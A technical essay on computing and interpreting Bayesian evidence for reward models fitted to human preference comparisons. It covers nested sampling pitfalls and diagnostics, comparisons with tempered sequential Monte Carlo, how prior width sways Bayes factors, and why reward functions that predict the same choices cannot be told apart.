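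With 100 live points, about 50 start on the lower plateau. Ordinary nested sampling replaces them one at a time and multiplies $X$ by $e^{-1/100}$ each time, so it estimates the remaining prior mass as $e^{-0.5} = 0.607$ when the true value is 0.5. *Nested sampling with plateaus* (Fowlie, Handley and Su, 2020) explains the discrepancy. The factor $e^{-1/N}$, for $N$ live points, allows for the fact that a replacement may itself soon become the worst point, which slows the shrinkage. While the program is clearing a plateau, no replacement can be the worst point, so the prior mass shrinks faster than this factor implies.

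For a plateau at zero likelihood that covers a fraction $f$ of the prior, they find that the overestimate is

$$\Delta \ln Z = -\ln(1-f) - f$$

In the running example, the lower plateau's likelihood is 59,049 times smaller than the upper one's, so the formula applies almost exactly. It gives an error of 0.19 in the log evidence, which makes the Bayes factor against the coin toss 8.3 instead of 6.8. Larger plateaus cause larger errors. A choice model in which people never make mistakes gives zero likelihood to every reward function under which some observed action was not the best available. If that rules out 99% of the prior, the calculated evidence is 37 times too high.

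*Nested Sampling And Likelihood Plateaus* (2020) proves that the one-dimensional integral stays valid when there are plateaus. Plateaus break only the assumption that prior draws are uniform in $X$, so the fix is to change how the program estimates the shrinkage. Fowlie and colleagues remove the tied points one by one without replacing them, reducing the number of live points each time, and then refill the set. Removing 50 of 100 points this way multiplies $X$ by about 0.502. In 1,000 test runs on a problem with a plateau over two-thirds of the prior, their estimates clustered around the exact answer, while the ordinary method was 0.43 too high. Their correction also works on finished MultiNest and PolyChord runs.

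Skilling's random labels correctly break ties between points of equal likelihood in principle, but they can interfere with the search for replacement points. MultiNest shrinks its ellipsoids as the estimated prior mass falls, even though the new point could lie anywhere on the plateau. No version of the method helps if all the live points are on one plateau, because nothing then indicates where the likelihood is higher. This could easily happen with a flexible reward model if a few weight settings rank nearly every pair correctly and a vast number do no better than chance.

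### Checking a run

The simplest check is to repeat the run with different random seeds and compare the spread of the results with the reported error. In *Nested Sampling with Slice-within-Gibbs*, five runs on a model of radon levels in Minnesota houses had a spread of 2.1, while the average reported error was 0.21. Someone who had run it only once would have underestimated the uncertainty by a factor of about ten.

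Agreement between runs is a weaker check, because they may all fail in the same way. Yallup and colleagues tried a tempered method on a 20-dimensional likelihood with six peaks, one of which held most of the mass. Its five runs gave a mean log evidence of −91.87 with a spread of 0.06, and the exact value was −73.68. Nested sampling's runs agreed less, with a spread of 1.03, but their mean of −72.49 was much closer to correct.

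Fowlie and colleagues devised a test that needs only one run. When a new point joins the live set, the program records its position in the list of likelihoods. A true draw is equally likely to land in any position. In the worked example with four live points, the three replacements entered at positions two, four and four, counting from the bottom. Three is far too few to reveal an uneven pattern, but thousands of iterations can. They check for one with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the observed cumulative distribution and the uniform one. Since a fault may affect only part of a run, they also test each stretch of $N$ iterations separately and correct the smallest p-value for the number of tests.

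Testing the stretches separately made a large difference for MultiNest. On the 50-dimensional Gaussian with tenfold enlargement, the median p-value was 0.38 for whole runs and about $10^{-24}$ for the worst stretch. But the test missed the error in the PolyChord runs with 50 slice steps, where $\ln Z$ was 2.48 too low and both median p-values were around 0.5. This is probably because a short chain leaves the new point near the survivor it started from. That survivor was chosen at random, so its position in the list was already uniformly distributed.

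The test sometimes raises false alarms too. On a two-dimensional problem with a single slice step, the p-values were tiny but the evidence was correct. The test has been useful elsewhere. *Importance nested sampling with normalising flows* (2023) reports 50 runs on a narrow curved likelihood, where the insertion positions were not uniform in four and eight dimensions, and the program overestimated the evidence in both. *An Order Statistics Post-Mortem on LIGO-Virgo GWTC-2 Events Analysed with Nested Sampling* (2022) applies the test to gravitational-wave analyses and calls it the simplest and most flexible check for its purposes.

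Rerunning with different settings catches some errors that the position test misses. Doubling the slice steps from 50 to 100 on the Gaussian moved $\ln Z$ by 2.4, several times the reported error and large enough to notice. Raising the number of live points should shrink the random error by a known factor. In a test by Yallup and colleagues, going from 100 to 4,000 live points cut the uncertainty from 0.80 to 0.13, close to the expected factor of $\sqrt{40}$. The larger run took only about 50% longer on a graphics processor.

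None of this replaces a trial on a similar problem with a known answer. For plateaus, Fowlie and colleagues built a "wedding cake" likelihood of stacked square tiers, whose evidence is a sum that can be computed directly. For reward models, a developer could start with the 20 comparisons, where $\ln Z$ is −12.69, and add weights that don't affect the choices. This would make the search harder without changing the exact answer.

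### Nested sampling against tempering in 2026

Tempered sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), the main competitor, applies tempering to a population of samples. Each time it raises the power $s$, it reweights the samples, copies those with high weights, and moves the copies with a short Markov chain.

Yallup and colleagues compared their nested slice sampling program with two versions of sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) on mixtures of Gaussians with randomly placed peaks, whose evidence they could calculate exactly. Each method used 1,000 samples and ran ten times. The nested sampler replaced 100 points at a time, using as many slice steps for each replacement as there were dimensions. One version of SMC moved its samples by random walk and the other by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients to make longer moves.

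| Average absolute error in $\ln Z$ | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Nested slice sampling | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| SMC with random-walk moves | 2.64 | 7.86 |
| SMC with Hamiltonian moves | 3.55 | 8.04 |

An error of 8 in $\ln Z$ changes a Bayes factor by a factor of about 3,000. The SMC estimates were nearly always too low because the runs failed to find all the peaks, and some Hamiltonian runs ran out of time before reaching the posterior. The nested sampler's errors were about as large as its error estimates.

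At least in ten dimensions, though, most of the difference between nested sampling and tempering came from how the samples moved, not from the route between prior and posterior. In a separate ten-dimensional comparison, the same team gave SMC the slice moves that their nested sampler uses. SMC then averaged −46.07 and nested sampling averaged −45.97, against an exact value of −46.05.

Mixtures with well-separated peaks are also harder than many reward models would be. With a linear reward, the Bradley–Terry likelihood is a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. The closest benchmark is a 25-parameter logistic regression on German credit data. Nested slice sampling gave −529.1 in 16 seconds, and the two SMC versions gave −529.5 and −529.2. Any of these methods can therefore easily handle a linear reward with about two dozen weights. On a harder regression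 problem with 11 parameters and many peaks, the three methods' averages ranged from 874 to 881, and there is no exact answer to check them against.

### Separate weights for each annotator

Annotators differ, so a more realistic reward model would give each of them their own weights, drawn from a shared distribution. With $J$ annotators, the number of parameters grows in proportion to $J$, and so does the computation needed for each likelihood evaluation. The number of iterations also grows with $J$, because each annotator adds information. The total computation for ordinary nested sampling therefore grows as $J^3$.

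*Nested Sampling with Slice-within-Gibbs* reduces this to $J^2$. Each comparison belongs to one annotator, so the total log likelihood is a sum of separate terms $\ell_j$. If the threshold is $\ell^*$, a change to annotator $k$'s weights is acceptable as long as

$$\ell_k > \ell^* - \sum_{j \neq k} \ell_j$$

Suppose the threshold is −1,200 and the other annotators' terms add up to −1,185. Annotator $k$'s term then only has to stay above −15, and the program can check that without using the other annotators' comparisons. It updates the shared parameters by slice sampling, works through the annotators one at a time, and by default repeats the cycle five times for each replacement.

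On a Gaussian test model with 250 groups, this method was more accurate than the ordinary one and used 8 million likelihood evaluations instead of a billion. With 1,000 groups and 1,001 parameters, its estimates of the log evidence averaged −2,204.2, and the exact value was −2,204.6. The spread between runs was 2.0, about twice the reported error, so close comparisons between models of this size would need repeated runs. The largest test, a model of stock-market volatility, had 2,519 parameters but no exact answer for comparison.

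The radon model allows another kind of check because it can be written in two mathematically equivalent ways, which must have the same evidence. The new method gave −1,130.0 for one and −1,132.7 for the other, with a spread of 2.1 for the second. SMC gave −1,130.5 and −1,127.6, a difference of 2.9, while reporting errors of only 0.06.

The method suits models in which each annotator has a few weights, but it would not work well if the annotators shared a large neural network, because every change to the network would alter all the terms at once.

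### What limits its use on reward models?

With demonstration data, the main obstacle is that each new reward function may require solving a planning problem. The cosmology example took 14 million slice steps, with around five likelihood evaluations each. A run of that length would take more than two years on one processor if each evaluation needed one second of planning, or about eight days if it needed a hundredth of a second.

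Bajgar and colleagues avoid the repeated planning by sampling the values $Q$ and working backwards to the reward, which is the value of an action minus the discounted value of what follows:

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

This takes far less computation than planning. However, their method produces a posterior, not the evidence. Converting a prior over rewards into a prior over values introduces a determinant, and they found that leaving it out hardly changed their posterior samples. An evidence calculation would have to keep the determinant, because without it the prior would no longer integrate to 1.

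When planning uses random simulation, the likelihood of the same reward function changes from one evaluation to the next. Yallup and colleagues warn that this violates a standard assumption of their sampler.

For neural reward models, the obstacle is the number of parameters. *Evidence Networks* (Jeffrey and Wandelt, 2023) describes nested sampling as onerous above roughly 100 parameters. *Likelihood Level Adapted Estimation of Marginal Likelihood for Bayesian Model Selection* (De, Farzad and colleagues, 2025) reports that MultiNest could not efficiently handle a 100-parameter heat-flow problem. Slice-based nested-sampling programs now handle hundreds of parameters, and thousands when the likelihood splits into parts. A reward model built on a language model can have billions. Its final scoring layer alone often has several thousand weights, and they don't divide up by annotator.

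### Estimators that avoid the search

Jeffrey and Wandelt skip the integral over parameters. They simulate many datasets from each of two models, drawing new parameters from the prior each time, and train a neural network to tell which model produced each dataset. With a suitable loss function, the ideal network's output is the log Bayes factor. In the running example, 15 long choices would appear in 4.8% of Model 1's datasets and 1.5% of Model 0's, so the network should learn to output $\ln 3.2$ for that count.

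The network doesn't take the models' parameters as input, so the number of parameters doesn't matter. But each of its training examples is generated by one of the two models. If real annotators behave like neither, the network has to extrapolate, and its estimate may differ from the true ratio of evidences, even though that ratio is still well defined.

Older approximations start from the best fit. Laplace's method treats the posterior as a Gaussian around its peak $\hat\theta$ and uses the curvature there, in the form of the matrix $A$ of second derivatives of the negative log posterior, to estimate its volume:

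$$\ln Z \approx \ln L(\hat\theta) + \ln \pi(\hat\theta) + \frac{d}{2}\ln 2\pi - \frac{1}{2}\ln\det A$$

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) keeps only the terms that grow with the number of observations $n$. In the scale used here it amounts to

$$\ln Z \approx \ln L(\hat\theta) - \frac{d}{2}\ln n$$

with $\hat\theta$ now the setting of highest likelihood. For the 20 comparisons, Laplace's method gives −12.71 and BIC gives −12.74, very close to the exact −12.69. Neither needs any sampling, so for a reward with a few well-determined weights and plenty of data, nested sampling may be unnecessary.

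### Why counting parameters fails for neural networks

BIC's penalty of $\frac{1}{2}\ln n$ per parameter is derived by assuming that the data determine every parameter to within a range proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Neural networks violate this assumption. For instance, if a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the output. The curvature in those directions is zero, so $\det A$ is zero and Laplace's formula gives infinity.

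The mathematician Sumio Watanabe worked out what replaces the parameter count. His result depends on how much of the prior predicts almost as well as the best-fitting parameter. For small $\varepsilon$, the share of the prior whose average loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum is proportional to $\varepsilon^\lambda (\ln 1/\varepsilon)^{m-1}$. The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and $m$ is a whole number called its multiplicity. For large $n$, up to a term that stays bounded,

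$$\ln Z \approx \ln L(\theta_0) - \lambda \ln n + (m-1)\ln\ln n$$

where $\theta_0$ is a best-fitting parameter. In an ordinary model, $\lambda = d/2$ and $m = 1$, which recovers BIC. In a neural network, $\lambda$ is often much smaller than $d/2$.

A tiny network shows the size of the effect. It replaces the single weight $w$ in the running example with a product $w = ab$, where $a$ and $b$ each have a uniform prior between −1 and 1. If 10,000 comparisons split exactly evenly between long and short answers, the data constrain $ab$ to be near zero, but either weight can be large if the other is small. Here $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$, while BIC counts two parameters and uses $d/2 = 1$.

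| Odds in favour of indifference | Exact | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Against one weight $w$ | 40 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| Against two weights, $w = ab$ | 9 to 1 | 10,000 to 1 |

BIC overstates the evidence ratio against the two-weight model by a factor of more than 1,000. It ranks that model below the one-weight model, although the two-weight model has higher evidence. Watanabe's formula, without its bounded term, gives a ratio of 11 to 1.

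The learning coefficient depends on the true process as well as the architecture, and it is known for few networks. Watanabe therefore also proposed an estimate of the log evidence that doesn't require it: the average log likelihood over a posterior with the likelihood raised to the power $1/\ln n$. For the 20 comparisons this gives −12.51. A nested sampling run already contains what is needed to calculate this estimate. For a network too large for nested sampling, a Markov chain would have to explore the flat directions, and if it mixes badly this estimate will be biased too.

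## How much of the ranking is decided by the prior?

Two developers could calculate the evidence exactly for the 20 comparisons of long and short answers and still disagree about which model it favours. Suppose each gives the reward weight $w$ a normal prior centred on zero, but one sets the standard deviation at 1 and the other at 10. The first gets a Bayes factor of 3.8 in favour of a length preference, while the second gets 0.71, which slightly favours indifference.

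| Standard deviation of the prior on $w$ | Bayes factor against indifference | Posterior mean of $w$ | Posterior mean of $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 1.16 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.072 | 1.17 | 0.75 |

Changing the prior from 10 to 100 hardly changes the estimates of $w$ and $p$, but it divides the Bayes factor by ten. Anyone who looked only at the fitted reward would conclude that the choice between those two priors didn't matter.

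### Posterior width over prior width

The factor of ten follows from the definition of the evidence. Take a flat prior of width $\Delta$ that covers all the settings the data allow. Its density is $1/\Delta$ everywhere, so it comes out of the integral. Now define the width of the likelihood, $\delta$, as the area under it divided by its height at the best fit $\hat\theta$. Then

$$Z = \frac{1}{\Delta}\int L(\theta)\, d\theta = L(\hat\theta)\,\frac{\delta}{\Delta}$$

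With a flat prior, $\delta$ is also the width of the posterior, and $\delta/\Delta$ is MacKay's Occam factor. *Bayesian Model Comparison* (Trotta, 2018) describes this factor as a penalty for wasted parameter space.

By the same definition, a normal prior with standard deviation $s$ has an effective width of about $2.5s$. In the running example, $\delta$ is 1.32 and the best fit beats indifference by a factor of 13.7. For a standard deviation of 10, the approximate evidence ratio is therefore $13.7 \times 1.32/25 = 0.72$, close to the exact value of 0.71. For a standard deviation of 1, the approximation gives 7.2 instead of 3.8, because that prior is far from flat over the range the data allow.

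Llorente, Martino and colleagues (2022), in *On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection*, consider what happens as the prior becomes infinitely wide. If the area under the likelihood is finite, the posterior converges to the normalised likelihood while the evidence goes to zero. They conclude that a diffuse prior, the usual way to stay neutral when estimating parameters, is highly informative when comparing models.

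The effect multiplies across parameters. If one reward model has ten more weights than its rival, and the data determine all of them well, making every prior ten times wider changes the Bayes factor by a factor of $10^{10}$. A weight that doesn't affect the likelihood doesn't change the evidence, however wide its prior. Thorngren, Sing and Mukherjee (2025), in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Significance*, fitted a line plus a sine wave to simulated data and tested whether the line had a slope, which adds one parameter. The Bayes factor for a slope was 2,465 when the priors had a standard deviation of 2 and 9.89 when they had a standard deviation of 1,000, although the posteriors were largely identical.

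They also point out a temptation specific to nested sampling. Narrower priors make a run converge faster, so people narrow them for convenience, which raises the evidence. If the posterior looks the same afterwards, a researcher may think the two analyses are equivalent and report the original priors.

With more data, the prior has less effect on which model ranks higher, but its contribution to $\ln Z$ does not shrink. With 75 long answers out of 100, the three priors in the table give Bayes factors of about 61,000, 11,000 and 1,100. The last two still differ by a factor of ten, but the prior's standard deviation would now have to exceed 100,000 to reverse the ranking.

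### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

Suppose instead that annotators choose the long answer in 5,112 of 10,000 comparisons. This is 2.24 standard deviations from an even split, the same as 15 out of 20, and a significance test at the 5% level would reject indifference in both cases. With the logistic prior, the Bayes factor was 3.2 in favour of a length preference after the 20 comparisons, but it is 6.5 in favour of indifference after the 10,000. With a normal prior of standard deviation 10, the Bayes factor after the 10,000 is 41 in favour of indifference.

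Harold Jeffreys had noted this discrepancy by 1939, and Dennis Lindley presented it as a paradox in 1957. Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, derives the scaling behind it:

$$B_{01} \propto \frac{\tau}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}}\; e^{-z^2/2}$$

Here $B_{01}$ is the Bayes factor for the simpler model, $\tau$ is the width of the prior, $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ is the uncertainty after $n$ observations, and $z$ is the distance from the simpler model in standard deviations. If $z$ stays fixed while $n$ increases, the Bayes factor for the simpler model grows without limit. The statistician Maurice Bartlett soon pointed out that Lindley had left out $\tau$, and that the result also depends on this often arbitrary width.

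The significance test measures how surprising the data are under indifference, and the Bayes factor compares that surprise with the surprise under Model 1. The data are surprising under Model 1 too, because weights of around 1 or 2 are typical under its prior and the weight found was only 0.045.

How sensible the Bayesian answer is depends on whether anyone believes the simpler model. Cousins observes that the reversal requires a hypothesis much narrower than the measurement uncertainty, and argues that particle physicists often believe such hypotheses. It is harder to believe that annotators are indifferent to length, because with 10,000 comparisons this would have to mean that length shifts their choices by well under half a percentage point.

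A different shape of prior can postpone the problem. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) uses a scale-invariant prior, which gives effects between 0.01 and 0.1 the same probability as effects between 0.1 and 1. The Bayes factor then stays constant as $n$ grows, until the estimated effect is near or below the smallest the prior allows. The Bayes factor still depends on how many orders of magnitude the prior covers.

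### Priors that do not integrate to one

The widest possible prior assigns the same density $c$ to every real value of $w$. Statisticians call it improper because its total probability is infinite. The posterior is still well defined because $c$ cancels in Bayes' rule, but the evidence is proportional to $c$, whose value is arbitrary. In the running example the Bayes factor is $18c$, so $c = 1$ gives strong support for a length preference, while $c = 0.01$ gives support for indifference.

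Nested sampling can't start with an improper prior, because its first step is to draw points from the prior. Cutting the prior off at ±1,000 lets the program run, but only by setting $c$ to 1/2,000. Llorente and colleagues allow an improper prior only if every model shares the parameter, such as a bias towards whichever answer appears first, and gives it the same prior. The unknown constants then cancel in the ratio.

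### Reward scale as a belief about consistency

In a choice model, a prior with a width of 10 or 100 puts most of its probability on near-certain preferences, even though it may seem to assume little about the reward. Under Bradley–Terry, an annotator chooses the better answer more than 99% of the time once the reward difference exceeds 4.6. A normal prior with standard deviation 10 puts 65% of its probability on differences at least that large in either direction, and only 7% on choice rates between 30% and 70%. At a standard deviation of 100, the share of near-certain preferences is 96%. Newman, Villa and King (2025), in *Logistic regression models*, call the resulting distribution over choice probabilities a "bathtub" because it piles up at 0 and 1 and is nearly empty in the middle.

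This also explains an exception to the rule that wider priors lower the evidence. If all 20 annotators had chosen the long answer, no finite weight would fit best and the area under the likelihood would be infinite. Widening the prior from 1 to 10 to 100 would then have raised the evidence from 0.006 to 0.36 to 0.49. A wide prior predicts that the annotators will be unanimous, so its evidence is lower on the actual data, where five of them disagreed.

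Likewise, the likelihood under the Boltzmann rule depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the reward, so a prior on the scale of the reward is a prior on how reliably people act on it.

Newman and colleagues work out which priors avoid the bathtub. The logistic prior from the running example avoids it, as does a nearly identical normal prior with variance $\pi^2/3$, or standard deviation 1.81. The normal prior gives a Bayes factor of 3.1 in this example, against 3.2 for the logistic. With more features, the prior on each weight has to be narrower, because the features' contributions to the reward difference add up. For 20 standardised feature differences, the standard deviation per weight should be about 0.41. Keeping it at 1.81 would give the total reward difference a standard deviation of 8.1, and more than half of all preferences would again be over 99% one-sided.

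Symmetry arguments don't determine the prior's width. In *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, Whelan (2017) lists requirements for a fair prior when rating sports teams, such as treating all teams alike and ensuring that adding a team that has played no games changes nothing. Two families of priors, one normal and one generalised logistic, meet all his requirements, but each has a free parameter that controls its width.

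### Default priors on network weights

A developer can say what the prior's width means for a reward with one weight, but this is much harder for a neural network. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021), like several other works, reports that the most common choice is an isotropic Gaussian, which gives every weight an independent normal prior of the same width. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a network has so many more weights than it needs that the link between their distribution and the data becomes obscure. *laplax* (2025), which describes a software library for approximate Bayesian inference, calls formulating a good prior on the weights "virtually impossible".

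The deeper the network, the more sensitive the reward scale is to the width of the prior on its weights. In a ten-layer ReLU network without bias terms, doubling every weight multiplies the reward by $2^{10}$, or 1,024. A modest change in the prior width could therefore take the model from predicting that annotators often choose the lower-reward option to predicting that they almost never do.

*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) defends Gaussian priors against a similar complaint. Critics had shown that networks drawn from a wide prior each put nearly all images into a single class. The paper replies that the average over many such networks is reasonable, and that the bias toward one class disappears quickly once data arrive. This is a good defence of the fitted network's predictions, but it helps less with the evidence, which also counts the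 predictions made before the bias disappeared.

One remedy is to put the prior on functions instead of weights. The *laplax* library supports this with Gaussian processes, which let the user specify how large and how smooth the function should be. A developer could then specify how much the reward typically differs between two answers, which they might have a belief about.

### Is the prior part of the hypothesis?

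Defenders of the evidence regard its dependence on the prior as the purpose of the method. Hu and McEwen (2026), in *Efficient prior sensitivity analysis for Bayesian model comparison*, write that Bayesian comparison implements Occam's razor through this sensitivity. On this view, "length matters" is too vague to test until a typical effect size, such as a factor-of-three shift in the odds, gives it definite predictions. Thorngren and colleagues accept this where researchers have thought hard about their priors, and cite the detection of planets from the motion of their stars as an example.

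The objection is that most priors don't represent anyone's hypothesis. Hu and McEwen say that arbitrary priors make the comparison arbitrary. Thorngren and colleagues cite a textbook in which Andrew Gelman and co-authors advise against choosing models by Bayes factor for this reason. In *Scalable Simulation-Based Model Inference with Test-Time Complexity Control*, Gloeckler, Manzano-Patrón and colleagues (2026) add that the complexity penalty the prior implies may not suit the task. They observe that people often adjust the trade-off between simplicity and fit after seeing the data, and their program has an explicit setting for that trade-off.

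For reward models, the defence holds only to the extent that the prior describes people. Developers know something about how often annotators contradict each other, so a prior on the reward scale can be a real hypothesis. But an isotropic Gaussian over a billion weights is a convention, and if doubling its width reverses the ranking of two architectures, the data alone don't determine that ranking.

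### Simulating choices from the prior

A prior predictive check shows what data a prior predicts before any real data come in. The developer draws weights from the prior, simulates annotators' choices, and looks at whether real annotators could behave that way. With a prior standard deviation of 10, 73% of simulated sets of 20 comparisons are unanimous, compared with 1.3% when the standard deviation is 1.

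Simulating how often annotators agree is even more useful, because agreement can be measured without knowing the reward. If two people with the same reward function judge the same pair of answers, they agree on average 59% of the time under the prior with standard deviation 1, 67% under the logistic prior, and 92% under the prior with standard deviation 10. A developer whose annotators agreed on about two-thirds of pairs in an earlier project would have reason to prefer the logistic prior. The same simulation works for a neural reward model, where inspecting the weights would reveal nothing.

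### Reporting a range

Several defensible priors usually remain after this check, so the next step is to see how much the answer varies among them. For the 20 comparisons, the Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance about a probability, gives a Bayes factor of 2.4. *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (2009) recommends a Cauchy distribution (a bell curve with heavy tails) with scale 2.5, which gives a Bayes factor of 1.9 when applied to $w$. The Bayes factor favours a length preference under all the defensible priors, but not strongly under any of them.

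An upper limit on the Bayes factor can show how strong the evidence could be without a list of priors. In the running example, 20 comparisons split 15 to 5. A model's evidence can't exceed its best-fit likelihood, so no prior gives a Bayes factor above 13.7 for a length preference. Trotta suggests a stricter limit that considers only priors that are symmetric around the simpler model's parameter value and highest there. That limit is 4.5, so these comparisons can't provide strong evidence for a length preference under any such prior.

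Ormondroyd, Handley and colleagues (2025) show how to report such a range in *Dynamic or Systematic?*, which uses nested sampling to test whether one group of supernova measurements had a constant error in brightness. With the supernova data alone, the log Bayes factor for an error was 0.76, and a prior 2.14 times wider would have cancelled it. They concluded that the data gave no practical evidence of an error. Adding a second dataset raised the log Bayes factor to 4.14. Cancelling that would have required a prior 62 times wider, which would have allowed errors they considered completely unreasonable. A later recalibration of the supernovae reduced the required factor to 13. These factors are more informative than a verbal grade because readers can judge whether a prior that wide is plausible.

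The choice of prior can affect some model comparisons more than others within the same analysis. *The Neptunian ridge through the lens of TESS* (2026), a study of exoplanets, repeated its comparison under two narrower and two wider sets of priors. The same model came first every time. Its log Bayes factor ranged from 0.97 to 2.67 against one alternative, but only from 1.90 to 2.10 against another.

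When one model is a special case of the other, the Savage–Dickey ratio shows which priors need checking. Trotta gives it as

$$B_{01} = \frac{p(w = 0 \mid D)}{\pi(w = 0)}$$

The Bayes factor for indifference ($w = 0$) is the posterior density at zero divided by the prior density there. Widening the prior's standard deviation from 10 to 100 lowers the prior density at zero from 0.040 to 0.0040 but barely changes the posterior density, which goes from 0.056 to 0.055, so the Bayes factor rises about tenfold. The priors on the shared weights cancel if they are independent of the prior on $w$. A developer deciding whether to add a length term to a 20-weight reward would then need to vary only the prior on the length weight.

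Hu and McEwen can estimate the evidence under a new prior without rerunning the sampler, by reweighting existing posterior samples by the ratio of the new prior to the old one. In a cosmological example this took 10 to 30 minutes on one processor core, up to 6,000 times less computation than a new run. After a nested sampling run the calculation can be simpler, because the average of those ratios over the old posterior equals the new evidence divided by the old. Both methods fail if the new prior favours parameter values that the old samples barely cover, so Hu and McEwen check whether a few samples carry most of the weight and rerun the sampler if they do.

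### Using some of the data to form the prior

The simplest way to set the width from the data is to pick the one that maximises the evidence, which statisticians call empirical Bayes. *A Fast Bayesian Method for Coherent Gravitational Wave Searches with Relative Astrometry* (2025) uses a similar approach, correcting the evidence for a signal to what a better-fitting prior range would have given. In the running example, the evidence is highest at a standard deviation of about 1. But this method can never favour indifference, because a width of zero is always available and makes the two models identical.

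Averaging over prior widths is safer than choosing one. If standard deviations of 1, 10 and 100 are equally likely, the Bayes factor is 1.5. Including two bad widths in the average lowers the evidence by at most a factor of three, but choosing one of them could lower it by a factor of 50. Llorente and colleagues warn that averaging replaces the choice of a width with the choice of a distribution over widths.

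They also describe splitting the data, using one part to turn a vague prior into a reasonable one and the rest to compare the models. Suppose the first four annotators split 3 to 1 in favour of long answers. Updating on those four and calculating the Bayes factor for the other 16 gives 4.0, 3.4 and 3.4 for prior standard deviations of 1, 10 and 100, so the result now barely depends on the prior's width. But if the first four had all chosen the long answer, updating the widest prior would have put nearly all its probability on unanimity, and its Bayes factor for the remaining 16 would have been 0.009.

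The fractional Bayes factor removes this dependence on order. Instead of setting aside particular observations, it raises the whole likelihood to a small power $b$ and divides:

$$Z_b = \frac{\int L(\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\, d\theta}{\int L(\theta)^b\,\pi(\theta)\, d\theta}$$

With $b = 1/5$, the 15 long and 5 short choices count as 3 and 1 in the denominator, so the results are again 4.0, 3.4 and 3.4, regardless of the order of the choices. A single nested sampling run gives both integrals. The developer still has to choose $b$. The result measures how well a partly trained model predicts, which may be closer to what they want to know than how well an untrained one does.

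## Can the evidence separate reward functions that predict the same choices?

Enough comparisons will show whether annotators care about length, even if we start from a poor prior. But no number of comparisons can distinguish reward functions that predict exactly the same choices, such as two that differ only by a constant.

### Constants and scale

The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. Annotators normally compare two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt $x$, so if $r'(x,a) = r(x,a) + c(x)$, then

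$$r'(x,a) - r'(x,b) = r(x,a) - r(x,b)$$

Suppose one reward model scores two answers to a medical question 2 and 1, and two answers to a request for a joke 5 and 4. A second model gives the medical answers the same scores but scores the jokes −5 and −6. Both predict that annotators will choose the higher-scored answer in each pair 73% of the time. Training that only compares answers to the same prompt would have the same result with either model. But a developer who used the scores to find the prompts a system handles worst would pick the medical question with the first model and the joke request with the second.

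A larger reward scale can also offset noisier choices, since only $\beta r$ affects the choices. Someone with $\beta = 1$ facing a reward difference of 2 and someone with $\beta = 2$ facing a difference of 1 both choose the better option 88% of the time. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what various kinds of data leave undetermined even in unlimited amounts. They take $\beta$ as known, and in that case noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones, because the error rate shows how far apart two options are as well as which is better.

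### Moving reward from one step to another

When behaviour has several steps, reward can move between them without changing what anyone does. Let $\Phi(s)$ be any function of the state, called a potential, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor. Potential shaping replaces the reward for going from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

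Over a route of $n$ steps, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$. The second term is the same for every route from the same start, and the first is zero if the potential is zero where the routes end. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping preserves the best course of action in every environment. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, the only other change to the reward guaranteed to do this is multiplying it by a positive number.

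For example, a commuter can drive straight to the office or stop at a café first, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. Reward B below is Reward A shaped by a potential of 10 at the café and 0 elsewhere.

| Step | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Home to café | 3 | 12 |
| Café to office | 0 | −10 |
| Home to office | 2 | 2 |
| Discounted total via the café | 3 | 3 |

With $\beta = 1$, both rewards predict that the commuter stops at the café 73% of the time. Under Reward A the café is mildly pleasant, and under Reward B arriving is delightful and leaving is miserable.

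Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count how much freedom this leaves when the reward depends on the state and the action. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward function has $nk$ unknown values. Behaviour provides only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so one number per state remains free. They use the maximum-entropy choice model, which is closely related to the Boltzmann rule but assumes that people also value variety in their own actions. They prove that under this model, any assignment of values to states gives a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly.

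*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that one of these rewards is the logarithm of the action probabilities. For the commuter, this reward is −0.31 for heading to the café, −1.31 for driving straight to work and 0 for leaving the café. It only records what the commuter does, but it gives any set of commutes the same likelihood as the commuter's real reward does.

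Researchers have known from the beginning that different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of rewards under which a given behaviour is optimal, and suggested choosing the one under which it beats the alternatives by the widest margin. The set includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour optimal. The evidence can distinguish this reward from one that favours the observed behaviour, because a zero reward under the Boltzmann rule predicts random choices, as Model 0 did for the 20 comparisons. The evidence can't distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping, because they predict the same choices.

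The ties also appear in experiments. In *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*, Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) calculated the likelihood of 50 demonstrations in a small grid world where the aim was to collect coins. Reward parameters that were far apart had identical likelihoods, and their search found parameters that fitted the demonstrations better than the true reward did.

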